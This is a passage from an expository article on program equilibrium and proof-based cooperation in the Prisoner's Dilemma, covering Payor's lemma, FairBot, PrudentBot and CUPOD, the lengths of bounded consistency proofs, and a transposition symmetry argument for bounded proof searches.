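With three players, simple simulation no longer works. A program that simulates both of its opponents starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average, or 1.9 when ε is 0.05, so the runs multiply and the process has only about a 5% chance of ever ending. Simulating one opponent chosen at random would avoid this growth, but a program that finds in simulation that player 2 defects could not determine whether player 2 was exploiting the others or punishing player 3.

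Cooper and colleagues solved the problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and this count limits the depth of its simulations. It removes numbers from the start of the sequence before passing it to the programs it simulates, so their counts are lower and every branch ends. These programs can achieve, in equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others could limit them to. Without shared randomness, simulation cannot produce every equilibrium that Tennenholtz obtained by comparing program texts.

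### Payor's lemma

Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) returned to proof search but replaced Löb's theorem with a lemma by James Payor.

**Payor's lemma.** If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

The proof uses only D1, which turns a proof of φ into a proof of □φ, and D2, which distributes □ over implication.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Tautology |
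| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Line 1, D1 and D2 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Line 4 and D1 |
| 6 | x | Lines 5 and 3 |

Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so x would also follow from that theorem. Payor's proof instead uses the assumption a second time, so it needs neither D3 nor the auxiliary self-referring sentence ψ. Critch counted about six lines of logic in Payor's proof, compared with about 18 in a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem.

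Critch stated his result for three agents, but two are enough to show how it works. Let E be "A and B both cooperate". Suppose A's and B's theories both extend PA, and let □φ now mean that both theories prove φ. Each agent cooperates if its own theory proves □E → E, which states that if both theories prove that both agents cooperate, then both agents cooperate. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* describes this as checking that the group is trustworthy before joining it.

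1. If both theories prove □E → E, both agents find a proof and cooperate, so E is true.
2. PA can verify this from the agents' code, so it proves □(□E → E) → E.
3. D1 and D2 hold for the combined □, because they hold for each theory. By Payor's lemma, PA proves E.

Line 5 of the lemma's proof is the sentence both agents are looking for, so both cooperate. Adding a third agent changes only the definitions of E and □.

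Payor's follow-up, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, describes a mixed pair that is even simpler. Agent A cooperates if PA proves "if my cooperation is provable, B cooperates", or □a → b, where a and b stand for the two agents' cooperation. Agent B cooperates if PA proves a. B's code directly implies □a → b, so A finds a proof of it and cooperates. PA can verify that A cooperates, so B cooperates too. A avoids the regress by assuming that B will find a proof of A's cooperation, then checking what B would do.

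### The same agent under another name

A's condition is equivalent to FairBot's when the searches are unbounded. *Comparing Payor and Löb* (2025) observes that □x and □(□x → x) are equivalent, since line 2 gives one direction and the formalised Löb's theorem gives the other. The argument for A, defined by a ↔ □(□a → b), is as follows.

1. If □b, then PA also proves the weaker sentence □a → b, so A cooperates.
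2. Conversely, suppose a. A has found a proof of □a → b, and PA can verify that finding it makes A cooperate. PA therefore proves a, and so proves □a.
3. From □a → b and □a, PA proves b. Hence a ↔ □b, which is FairBot's definition.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) presented this agent as an easier-to-analyse alternative to FairBot. A follow-up post that July was titled "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot". Payor had already admitted in 2023 that the mechanism in his constructions "really does echo Löb's theorem".

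As with FairBot, PA therefore cannot prove that the new agent defects against DefectBot. Payor's lemma does not help, because it can only establish that a proof exists.

PA cannot prove that A's cooperation is unprovable (¬□a), and in this case that limitation also protects A. A reader of Critch's post noticed that □a → b is trivially true if ¬□a holds. If PA could prove ¬□a, A would find a proof of □a → b whatever B did, and would cooperate with a defector.

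The same limitation defeated an attempt to build a new PrudentBot. In the comments on the 2026 post, its author proposed an agent that consults no third program. It cooperates if PA proves both of these:

- If my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates.
- If my defection is provable, my opponent defects.

The author then realised that the agent would not cooperate with FairBot. In fact, it never cooperates with anyone. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove both that the agent cooperates and that it defects, so the two sentences would require the opponent to both cooperate and defect, which is impossible. If PA proved the two sentences, it would therefore also prove its own consistency, and it has no such proof.

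Giving the search a budget also removes the agent's protection, because PA can prove that some bounded searches fail. If A assumes that its cooperation has a proof of at most k symbols, and PA has a short refutation of this, A will cooperate with DefectBot. One commenter on Critch's post suggested that when A checks proofs of length i, it should assume only that its cooperation has a proof of at most i + C symbols, where C covers the extra symbols needed to turn the proof A finds into a proof that A cooperates. The assumption is then true whenever A acts on it. In the same discussion, Critch sketched a bounded version of Payor's lemma but had not yet worked out the proof lengths.

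### Prices instead of proofs

A program that has not yet found a proof might still have good reason to expect cooperation. Löb's theorem doesn't carry over well to degrees of belief. *Comparing Payor and Löb* notes that someone can be confident that their belief about x is accurate while thinking x unlikely. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* treats Payor's lemma as a better starting point because it needs only D1 and D2.

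*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, deals with uncertainty about unproved sentences. Each day, a logical inductor gives each sentence a price between 0 and 1, as if the sentence were a share that pays 1 if it is true, while a slow process reveals more and more theorems. The only requirement on the prices is that no polynomial-time trader that risks a bounded amount can make an unbounded profit. Levine suggests applying logical induction to the sentence "my opponent cooperates".

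Suppose PA proves that the opponent cooperates. After the proof appears, every share bought at 0.9 is certain to gain 0.1. If the price kept returning to 0.9 or below, a trader could buy one share each time and make an unbounded profit. The price must therefore tend to 1. If PA proves that the opponent defects, the price must tend to 0. When the opponent's action depends on a bounded search, PA can prove which action it takes, so the price eventually approaches the right value, possibly before the inductor receives a failure certificate.

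But the condition has no deadline, and an agent has to act on a particular day. Traders can make only a bounded profit from finitely many bad prices, so the price on that day can be completely wrong without violating the condition. An agent that cooperates whenever the price exceeds 0.95 has no guarantee that its opponent will cooperate, or even cooperate 95% of the time.

An opponent that can compute today's price for its own cooperation can also cooperate exactly when that price is below 1/2, so the price always points towards the wrong action.

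When an unbounded proof search fails, a logical inductor that learns only PA's theorems may never become certain that it fails. For example, "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to Con(PA), which PA neither proves nor refutes. If the inductor's price for this sentence tended to 1, a trader could bet against it at ever better odds, risking 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, with each bet paying 1 if the sentence is false. The total risk would stay below 1, and PA would never rule out that all the bets pay. Logical induction counts such possible winnings as profit, so the price cannot tend to 1.

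## 1979 to 2026: the cost of proving that a bounded search fails

When a search with budget k fails, PA can prove that it fails. But an agent that needs this proof has its own budget, so the length of the shortest such proof matters. Logicians have studied this length since 1979, for reasons unrelated to games, and the outcomes of several matches depend on a detail they haven't settled.

### From a refutation to a failure certificate

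When FairBot_k plays DefectBot, it tries to prove the false sentence φ, "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot_k". For all but very small k, ¬φ has a proof of length at most k, which only requires inspecting DefectBot's code. A failure certificate must instead prove that no string of at most k symbols proves φ. The obvious certificate checks these strings one at a time. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) notes that the number of candidates is exponential in their length. With an alphabet of 100 characters and k = 1,000, this certificate must rule out about 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings.

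We can use the refutation of φ to get a shorter proof. If φ had a proof of at most k symbols, joining it to the refutation would give a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than k symbols. So we only need to rule out proofs of contradictions up to that length. Let Con(PA, n) be the sentence "no contradiction has a proof of length at most n". PA proves this sentence for each particular n, but it cannot prove the single statement that covers all n, because that statement is Con(PA).

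There is also an implication in the other direction. A contradiction implies everything, so a short proof of a contradiction would give a slightly longer proof of φ. PA can therefore prove both of these, using few symbols:

Con(PA, k + a) → ¬□ₖφ

¬□ₖφ → Con(PA, k − b)

The numbers a and b cover the extra symbols needed to join the proofs. For sentences about programs with budget k, they grow like a power of lg k, so they are much smaller than k. The first implication requires a short refutation of φ, but the second holds for any φ that is short compared with k. The second is the bounded version of ¬□φ → Con(PA), which is why PA cannot prove that any unbounded search fails. PA can prove that a bounded search fails, but the proof can't be much shorter than the shortest proof that PA has no contradiction of length up to about k.

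### A program that does the opposite of what it proves

When a search with budget k fails, there is not always a proof of at most k symbols that establishes what the program does next. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program they call AntiBot, which searches, with budget k, for a proof that it defects against a copy of itself. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects.

1. Suppose AntiBot finds a proof that it defects. Because PA is sound, it does defect. But a successful search makes it cooperate, so this is impossible.
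2. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects.
3. "AntiBot defects" is now a true sentence with no proof of length at most k, since AntiBot would have found any such proof.

PA can still prove the sentence by checking every string, but the proof must be longer than k. A few more steps turn a certificate that AntiBot's search fails into a proof of the sentence, so the certificate can be shorter than k by at most those few steps.

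Without a budget, a search for a proof of its own failure also fails, but PA can never prove this. PA can prove the failure if the search has a budget, but only with proofs that are too long for AntiBot to find.

AntiBot is an artificial case, and it gives only a minimum length for one certificate. To find out how long certificates are in general, we need to know how long proofs of Con(PA, n) are.

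### Friedman's question and the known bounds

In 1979, Harvey Friedman asked whether a theory can prove its own consistency up to length n in at most polynomially many symbols in n. He had already proved a lower bound of n^ε for some ε > 0. Pudlák found the answer in the 1980s and reviews it, along with the question, in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016).

The lower bound comes from a sentence stating that it has no proof of length at most k. "AntiBot defects", written δ below, is such a sentence, because AntiBot defects exactly if it finds no proof of length at most k that it defects.

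1. Every proof of δ is longer than k.
2. Suppose δ did have a proof of at most k symbols. PA could check that proof, and so prove □ₖδ. But □ₖδ implies ¬δ, so PA would prove a contradiction. Let n be the length of that proof.
3. PA can carry out step 2 itself in a few symbols, so it has a short proof of Con(PA, n) → δ.
4. A proof of Con(PA, n) therefore becomes a proof of δ when we add those few symbols. By step 1, it must have nearly k symbols or more.

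The strength of the bound depends on how much larger n is than k, which depends on how much work it takes to check a proof inside the theory. If this work is proportional to the proof's length, n is a fixed multiple of k, so the lower bound is nearly proportional to n. If we use only the degree-16 polynomial bound that Duclaux and colleagues proved for their system, n is about k¹⁶, which gives a lower bound of about n^(1/16). Pudlák obtained a lower bound of n/log² n, up to a constant factor, for proof systems with a rule that lets a proof name an object once it has shown that the object exists.

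Pudlák also proved a polynomial upper bound, which covers PA. His proof uses soundness only for proofs of bounded length. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for any fixed level of complexity, some formula defines truth for sentences up to that level. Proofs of at most n symbols contain only formulas of limited complexity, so one such definition covers them all. PA can then prove that the axioms in these proofs are true and that the rules preserve truth, so every line is true and no such proof ends in 0 = 1. The truth definition gets longer as n grows, so Pudlák had to show that its length and the length of the proofs about it stay polynomial in n.

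An outside observer uses this argument to see at once that FairBot_k's search against DefectBot fails. An agent using PA can't assume that PA is sound, but it can prove the part of PA's soundness needed for proofs of n symbols. Chow (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, points out that the polynomial bound is exponentially better than checking every string.

The table compares these lengths when n is a billion, ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms. The exponent 2 in the third row is only an example.

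| Length of a proof of Con(PA, n) | For n = 10⁹ |
|---|---|
| n/log² n, the better lower bound | about 1.1 million |
| n | 1 billion |
| n², one possible polynomial upper bound | 10¹⁸ |
| Checking every string | more than 10^(2,000,000,000) |

If every program in a match has the same budget, the question is whether a proof in the second row exists. Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem, and as far as they know it is open. Even an upper bound proportional to n might not be enough, since a proof of length 10n would be ten times too long. Pudlák gives a proportional bound for certain theories with finitely many axioms, in systems with the naming rule, but PA has infinitely many axioms.

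The answer might also depend on the proof system used. Pudlák can mostly ignore this, because converting a proof from one standard system to another increases its length at most polynomially. That is accurate enough for his question, but here even doubling the length could change the outcome of a match. Friedman was interested in exact figures for particular systems close to ordinary mathematical practice. In a later mailing-list post, *774*, he described the status of such "hard numbers" as rather unclear.

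### FairBot_k against CupodTrollBot

The match between FairBot_k and CupodTrollBot depends on this problem. CupodTrollBot cooperates because it searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD(k) and finds none. FairBot_k has to prove, within its own budget, that CupodTrollBot cooperates.

Let e be the false sentence "FairBot_k and CUPOD(k) have the same code", and let t be "CupodTrollBot cooperates with FairBot_k". CupodTrollBot's code gives t ↔ ¬□ₖe, and PA can refute e by comparing the two texts. The two implications from before now become

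Con(PA, k + a) → t and t → Con(PA, k − b).

If FairBot_k finds a proof of t, a few more lines turn it into a proof of Con(PA, k − b). Duclaux and colleagues calculate that these lines add at most about (lg k)² symbols, because they include the number k written out. So if FairBot_k cooperates, PA can prove its own consistency up to almost length k in slightly more than k symbols. Conversely, if Con(PA, k + a) has a proof slightly shorter than k symbols, FairBot_k can derive t from it within its search limit.

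| Does t have a proof of at most k symbols? | FairBot_k, CupodTrollBot | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| No | D, C | 3, −1 |
| Yes | C, C | 2, 2 |

By contrast, the outcome is certain when FairBot_k plays DupocTrollBot, which defects if it proves that its opponent is exactly FairBot_k and cooperates with everyone else. The proof that two texts are identical is short, so for large k DupocTrollBot finds it and defects. The statement FairBot_k tries to prove, that its opponent cooperates, is then false, so FairBot_k finds no proof and defects too.

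The known bounds settle the match with CupodTrollBot if the two budgets are far enough apart. Suppose FairBot has budget m and CupodTrollBot has budget n, and both are large. If m is well below Friedman's bound n^ε, no certificate fits within m, so FairBot defects. If m is well above Pudlák's polynomial bound, a certificate fits and both cooperate. Equal budgets fall between these bounds, so the bounds don't settle that case.

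### Other matches with the same problem

Duclaux and colleagues analyzed the 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against itself, and determined the outcome of 69. The outcome of each of the other nine depends on whether one or more proofs that a search fails fit within the budget. The researchers proved what happens in each case.

In some of these matches, FairBot_k has to prove that its own search fails. A program called DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and then does the opposite of what the opponent did. FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with FairBot_k. DBot can simply run FairBot_k's search against DefectBot to the end, but FairBot_k has to prove in at most k symbols that this search finds nothing. If it can, both cooperate. Otherwise FairBot_k defects and gets 3.

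The game between CUPOD(k) and CIMCIC(k) involves two such proofs, one inside the other. CUPOD(k) cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. CIMCIC(k) cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates".

- If CIMCIC(k) finds its proof, both cooperate.
- If it doesn't, it defects. CUPOD(k) defects too if it can prove within k symbols that CIMCIC(k) defects.
- If neither search succeeds, CUPOD(k) cooperates with a defector and gets −1.

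Critch and colleagues posed this match as an open problem in 2022. They could rule out only the case where CUPOD(k) defects and CIMCIC(k) cooperates, because CUPOD(k) defects only after proving that its opponent does. Duclaux and colleagues showed that each of the three remaining outcomes corresponds to one of the cases above. They also showed that if either search succeeds, PA can prove its own consistency up to almost length k in slightly more than k symbols.

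They report results assuming that the certificates do not fit, then repeat the analysis assuming that they do. None of their theorems depends on either assumption. In one simulation with eight programs, those that earned more became more common. Whether the certificates fit affected only FairBot_k's matches against DBot and a similar program, EBot. Assuming they did not fit, all 1,000 random starting populations ended in full mutual cooperation. Assuming they did, 959 ended that way, and the other 41 were still at full defection when the simulation ended. More cooperation between individual programs thus led to slightly less cooperation in the population, perhaps because FairBot_k earns 2 instead of 3 against DBot and EBot when it finds the certificates.

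### PrudentBot with a budget

Critch and colleagues also asked whether PrudentBot has a version with a limited search. Duclaux and colleagues define one, PrudentBot(k), which must prove the same two things as the original: that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Each proof can have at most k symbols, and both proofs use the same theory.

Suppose PrudentBot(k) plays a copy of itself. The copy defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To pass the second check, PrudentBot(k) must prove within k symbols that the copy's search fails, which again amounts to proving Con(PA, n) for n close to k. Duclaux and colleagues prove that for all large k, both copies cooperate if PrudentBot(k) can do this and both defect if it can't. When it can, only the first check remains, and that is the condition under which two copies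 of FairBot_k cooperate.

The same two outcomes are possible when PrudentBot(k) plays FairBot_k, which also defects against DefectBot only because a search fails. The table gives the left-hand program's payoff for large k. Where an entry has two numbers, the first applies if the certificate does not fit and the second if it does.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot_k | PrudentBot(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
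| **FairBot_k** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 or 2 |
| **PrudentBot(k)** | 3 | 0 | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 |

With unbounded searches and PA+1, PrudentBot did at least as well as FairBot against all four programs. We don't know whether this still holds with a budget and one theory. If certificates do not fit within the budget, PrudentBot(k) gains one point against CooperateBot but loses two against FairBot_k.

Short certificates would not always help PrudentBot(k), because its opponents could use them too. PrudentBot(k) defects against CUPOD(k) for all large k. It gets 3 if CUPOD(k) cannot prove this within its budget and therefore cooperates, but 0 if CUPOD(k) can prove it and defects as well.

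### Giving one search a much larger budget

One possible remedy is to use two searches of very different sizes. The agent that used a weak and a strong theory, and consulted no third program, has a version with a small budget w and a large budget s. This version follows three steps.

1. If it finds a proof of at most w symbols that its opponent cooperates, it defects.
2. Otherwise, if it finds a proof of at most s symbols that its opponent cooperates, it cooperates.
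3. Otherwise, it defects.

Against CooperateBot, the small search succeeds once w is large enough, so the agent defects and gets 3. The agent never cooperates with a defector, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates.

When the agent plays a copy of itself, its small search must fail, because if it succeeded, both copies would defect and PA would have proved a false sentence. Each copy's large search must then find a proof that the other copy cooperates, and that proof must show that the other copy's small search fails. The proposal is to make s large enough for a proof that checks every string of up to w symbols.

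Even if w is only 1,000, such a proof has to deal with about 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings, so s must be larger than 10²⁰⁰⁰. A search through every string of up to 10²⁰⁰⁰ symbols would have to check about 100^(10²⁰⁰⁰) strings.

Even writing down such a large budget causes a problem. In binary, 100^w has more than 6w digits, and every sentence about the agent's match contains a description of the agent, including s. If s were written out, these sentences would be too long for the small search, and the agent could no longer prove within w symbols that CooperateBot cooperates with it, as the small search was meant to let it do. The code must therefore contain a short formula for s, such as 100^w, and the theory must be able to use that formula without writing out the digits.

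Pudlák's bound makes checking every string unnecessary. The small search's target is true if the copies cooperate, so it has no refutation, but the argument for AntiBot still applies. If the small search found a proof, the copy would defect, and checking that proof in PA would then yield a contradiction of length polynomial in w. Proving that no contradiction of that length exists takes a number of symbols polynomial in the length, so a large budget polynomial in w is enough for the certificate. If each of these two steps squared the length, w = 1,000 would require a certificate of about 10¹² symbols. The actual powers could be much higher. The degree-16 bound for the first step alone would give 10⁴⁸.

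A certificate that fits within the budget doesn't guarantee cooperation, because each agent also has to reason about what the other can prove. For example, we can give PrudentBot(k) a larger budget K for its second check. When this version plays a copy of itself, its first check still has only k symbols to prove that the copy cooperates. That proof must show that the copy's second check succeeds, which means that some certificate of at most K symbols exists. If that certificate is longer than k symbols, the proof can't simply include it.

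It can instead apply a general theorem that a suitable certificate exists for every k, which takes few extra symbols. PA cannot prove such a theorem for certificates that check every string, since the theorem would amount to Con(PA). Shorter certificates can avoid this difficulty. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) describes, for suitable theories, proofs of consistency up to length n that a machine can write out in polynomial time. A weak theory of arithmetic can prove the single statement that, for every n, the nth of these is a proof. This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because a theory that proves "for every n, this theory proves its own consistency up to length n" cannot in general prove that it is consistent. If the result covers PA in the agents' own proof system, PrudentBot with a suitable K cooperates with itself for large k.

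These proofs could also save the agent time. An alphabetical search for a certificate of 10¹² symbols is hopeless, but a program could write out the standard certificate and check it before trying anything else. Critch and colleagues similarly note that two copies of FairBot_k would finish almost at once if their search began with the right proof. Changing the order doesn't help a search that is going to fail, because it still has to go through every string.

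A larger budget helps only with smaller searches. A PrudentBot whose second check has a larger budget K can certify that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot. But if it meets a FairBot with budget K, it again has to certify that a search as large as its own fails.

### Using a stronger theory within the same budget

Duclaux and colleagues remark that once searches have budgets, there is no stronger system to move to. This is true of their programs, which all search the same system, but a designer could also keep the original PrudentBot's two theories and give each search a budget of k. Pudlák observes that any theory proving Con(PA) can prove Con(PA, n) in about lg n symbols, because Con(PA, n) is a particular case of Con(PA).

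A PrudentBot that uses PA+1 for its second check therefore has a short proof that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot. The axiom Con(PA) rules out short contradictions, which certifies that FairBot_k's search fails. Even at 1,000 × lg k symbols, the proof would be only about 30,000 symbols long when k is a billion. PA can also verify that this proof exists using little of its budget. Only the first checks then remain, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem gives mutual cooperation for all large k, both with FairBot_k and with another copy of PrudentBot. The designer has to trust that PA is consistent, but anyone who relies on PA's soundness already does.

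In this approach, the theory used to prove that a search fails must be stronger than the theory the search uses. If an agent uses PA and its opponent's failed search uses PA+1, the agent probably needs a much longer proof that the search fails. Pudlák conjectures that if one theory proves another's consistency, the weaker theory has no proofs of length polynomial in n showing that the stronger theory has no proof of a contradiction of length at most n.

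| Theory used for the certificate | Theory used by the failed search | Length of a proof of consistency up to n |
|---|---|---|
| PA+1 | PA | About lg n |
| PA | PA | Between n^ε and a polynomial in n |
| PA | PA+1 | More than any polynomial in n, if the conjecture holds |

In the last case, no budget polynomial in the opponent's budget would always be enough. A proof of the conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that can be checked, but not always found, in polynomial time.

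Not every stronger theory causes this problem. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* considers PA plus the slow consistency axiom, a weakened form of Con(PA). PA has polynomial-length proofs that this larger theory is consistent up to n. An agent using PA could therefore give polynomial-length proofs that some searches in the larger theory fail, such as a search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates.

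## 2022 to 2026: a symmetry argument between a program and its mirror image

Some matches between programs with equal budgets have a definite outcome no matter how long failure certificates are. One is FairBot_k against CUPOD(k), which defects if it proves within budget k that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. In 2022, Critch and colleagues listed this match among ten open problems. They saw a symmetry argument that would solve it except for a gap, which Duclaux and colleagues closed in 2026.

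### A generous program that defects against itself

CUPOD stands for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". FairBot_k appears in the 2022 paper as DUPOC(k), for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and it never cooperates with a defector. CUPOD(k) defects only after proving that its opponent defects. Since the theory is sound, it therefore never defects against a cooperator. This makes it seem nicer than FairBot_k, and many readers expected it to reach mutual cooperation more easily.

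Two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other for all large k. The bounded version of Löb's theorem gives a short proof that they defect, just as it gives a short proof that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate. Both copies find the proof, and each gets 0. Both players do better with a budget of ten symbols, which is too small for any such proof. Two copies of CUPOD(10) cooperate and get 2 each.

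Most people guess wrong about such matches. Critch and colleagues posed the FairBot_k version to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% predicted that the search would end without finding a proof and the program would defect, usually because of the apparent regress of proofs about proofs. Critch's blog post *osgt is weird* leads readers into the same mistake before correcting it.

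The 2022 paper also applies the result to human institutions. Two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If both reveal how they work, each may become confident that the other will defect, and so defect itself. Critch and colleagues suggest that an institution about to become transparent should first consider adopting FairBot_k's policy, which is to cooperate once it knows the other side will.

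### Each search succeeds only if the other fails

When FairBot_k plays CUPOD(k), it looks for a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates, which CUPOD(k) does exactly when its own search fails. CUPOD(k) looks for a proof that FairBot_k defects, which FairBot_k does exactly when its own search fails. Each search can succeed or fail, so there are four combinations to consider.

| FairBot_k's search | CUPOD(k)'s search | FairBot_k, CUPOD(k) | Payoffs |
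|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | C, D | −1, 3 |
| Succeeds | Fails | C, C | 2, 2 |
| Fails | Succeeds | D, D | 0, 0 |
| Fails | Fails | D, C | 3, −1 |

Soundness excludes the first row, where each program has proved something false about the other. Critch and colleagues conjectured that the last row is correct for large k.

Without budgets, the last row is certainly correct. Let a be "FairBot's search succeeds" and b be "CUPOD's search succeeds". Then PA proves a ↔ □¬b and b ↔ □¬a. These are the equations for two searches that each look for a proof that the other fails, and both fail. So FairBot defects and the unbounded CUPOD cooperates.

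That calculation depends on PA being unable to prove that any unbounded search fails. When the searches have budgets, either program might find a proof that the other's search fails, short enough to fit its own budget. The known bounds on the length of such proofs are too loose to rule this out, so the outcomes in the second and third rows remained possible.

Researchers disagreed about how far the unbounded results carry over to bounded agents. Barasz and colleagues wrote in 2014 that all their tools have equally useful bounded versions, and that their theorems would hold for bounded agents with the right parameters. Critch and colleagues called it unclear whether existing results in logic were adequate for all of those agents, and gave FairBot_k against CUPOD(k) as one of the matches that known results did not cover. Another of their open problems is to develop a version of provability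 logic that tracks proof lengths at every □.

They considered a shortcut but judged that it "isn't quite valid". FairBot_k and CUPOD(k) look like mirror images, so the two programs should take opposite actions, which leaves only (C, D) and (D, C). FairBot_k is unexploitable, which excludes (C, D). The problem is that exchanging C and D in FairBot_k's code does not exchange them inside the subroutine that checks proofs. A proof about cooperation that the checker accepts might therefore have no equally short counterpart about defection.

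### A proof system that treats the two actions alike

Duclaux and colleagues left the checker as it was and chose a proof system in which exchanging the two letters makes no difference to it. Their system, S, consists of PA with two extra constants, c_C and c_D, which name the actions. One further axiom states that the constants are 0 and 1, in one order or the other:

(c_C = 0 ∧ c_D = 1) ∨ (c_C = 1 ∧ c_D = 0).

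The axiom with c_C and c_D exchanged is also an axiom. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, and every symbol counts as one.

S cannot prove which constant is 0, but agents don't need this information. Under the ordinary reading, c_C is 0, and a certain sentence means that CooperateBot cooperates. If we swap the constants' values, the same sentence means that DefectBot defects, which is also true.

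*Transposing* a sentence means swapping c_C and c_D throughout. The first theorem is that a sentence has a proof of at most k symbols if and only if its transpose does. Transposing every line of a proof of either sentence gives a proof of the other with the same number of symbols.

1. The rules of logic do not depend on which constant appears, so each step remains valid.
2. PA's own axioms do not mention the constants, so they stay the same.
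3. Each version of the action axiom becomes the other version, which is also an axiom.
4. Every symbol has been replaced by one symbol, so the length is unchanged.

Transposing twice restores the original proof, so the theorem holds in both directions.

### Giving programs names that transpose

Next, we need to transpose sentences about programs. The transpose of a program exchanges C and D everywhere in its code, including in the sentences it tries to prove, so the transpose of FairBot_k is CUPOD(k). But sentences of arithmetic refer to a program by its code number, and an ordinary numeral contains neither c_C nor c_D. If the number of FairBot_k were 50, transposing a sentence about program 50 would give another sentence about program 50, when we need one about CUPOD(k).

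Duclaux and colleagues avoid this by naming programs indirectly. Suppose that FairBot_k has the number 50 and CUPOD(k) has the number 80, with cooperation coded as 0 and defection as 1. Both names start from the smaller number:

- FairBot_k is "program 50, with c_C in place of each action 0 and c_D in place of each action 1".
- CUPOD(k) is "program 50, with c_D in place of each action 0 and c_C in place of each action 1".

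When c_C is 0 and c_D is 1, the first description gives program 50 unchanged and the second gives program 80. Exchanging the constants turns each description into the other, so the transpose of "CUPOD(k) cooperates with FairBot_k" is, symbol for symbol, "FairBot_k defects against CUPOD(k)". These are the sentences that FairBot_k and CUPOD(k), respectively, try to prove.

### The outcome at every budget

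The match now takes four steps.

1. The two targets are transposes of each other, so either both have a proof of at most k symbols or neither does. The searches succeed or fail together.
2. Suppose both succeed. FairBot_k then cooperates and CUPOD(k) defects.
3. But FairBot_k has found a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates. S is sound, so this is impossible.
4. Both searches therefore fail. FairBot_k defects and gets 3, while CUPOD(k) cooperates and gets −1.

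The result holds for every k, whereas the 2022 conjecture was only about large k. The argument doesn't use Löb's theorem, so there is no unknown threshold. The order in which the programs try proofs doesn't matter either, since both check every proof within the budget before giving up.

Neither program finds the proof it searches for. The statements they try to prove are both true, since CUPOD(k) cooperates and FairBot_k defects, but neither statement has a proof of at most k symbols. S can prove each one by checking every string of at most k symbols, but that proof is longer than k symbols.

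Short proofs of consistency would not help, because they show that a search fails only when S can refute the target sentence, and both target sentences here are true.

S cannot prove the general theorem that FairBot_k defects against CUPOD(k) for every k either. If it could, applying that proof to a particular k would add only a small multiple of lg k symbols, so for large k the resulting proof would fit within the budget. CUPOD(k) would then find it and defect, but we have just shown that CUPOD(k) cooperates.

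The missing assumption is that S is consistent. Exchanging symbols in a string is a simple operation, so S can prove for all k that the two searches succeed or fail together. S can also prove that if both succeed, S is inconsistent, because CUPOD(k) then defects, which S can prove by reproducing the finite computation, while FairBot_k has found a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates. Adding the axiom that S is consistent is therefore enough to prove the outcome for every k. PA+1 serves the same purpose in the unbounded match.

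### Other matches that come in pairs

Duclaux and colleagues prove the more general theorem that transposing both programs in a match transposes both actions. Any known outcome therefore also gives the outcome of the transposed match. The proof follows the two matches step by step. A fixed action becomes the opposite action, a branch that depends on one action becomes a branch that depends on the other, and each proof search has the same result as its transposed counterpart.

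| Match | Outcome | Transposed match | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot_k, FairBot_k | C, C for large k | CUPOD(k), CUPOD(k) | D, D for large k |
| FairBot_k, CooperateBot | C, C for large k | CUPOD(k), DefectBot | D, D for large k |
| FairBot_k, DefectBot | D, D for every k | CUPOD(k), CooperateBot | C, C for every k |

The theorem concerns code and proofs, and the programs don't refer to payoffs. The argument therefore holds even though the two actions can lead to very different payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first row, for example, pairs an outcome worth 2 to each player with one worth 0.

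A program and its transpose therefore always take opposite actions against each other. A program that equals its own transpose cannot reach an action against itself, because it would have to take both. MirrorBot, a helper program in the 2026 paper, is an example. It runs its opponent against MirrorBot and returns the result, so its code contains neither C nor D. When it plays itself, it starts one simulation after another and never finishes.

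### What breaks the symmetry

The argument needs an exact match between proofs, and several ordinary design choices would spoil it.

If length were counted in letters and the actions were written "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT", each replacement of one word with the other would change the proof's length by three letters. A proof that mentions defection 1,000 times could grow by 3,000 letters and exceed the budget.

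With only one version of the action axiom, S could still derive the other, but the derivation would add up to d symbols to a transposed proof. If one search succeeded with a proof of at most k − d symbols, the other would succeed too, and soundness excludes both succeeding. But a longer proof of up to k symbols might have no counterpart within the budget, so the argument would not exclude the case where exactly one search succeeds. Duclaux and colleagues include both versions of the axiom to avoid this gap.

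The programs must also be exact transposes. Suppose sentences about a program refer to its full text, and someone adds a comment to FairBot_k. The transpose of the new program is CUPOD(k) with the same comment, so the theorem no longer applies to a match against the original CUPOD(k). The programs might still behave as before, but this proof would not show it.

### What happens when the budgets differ

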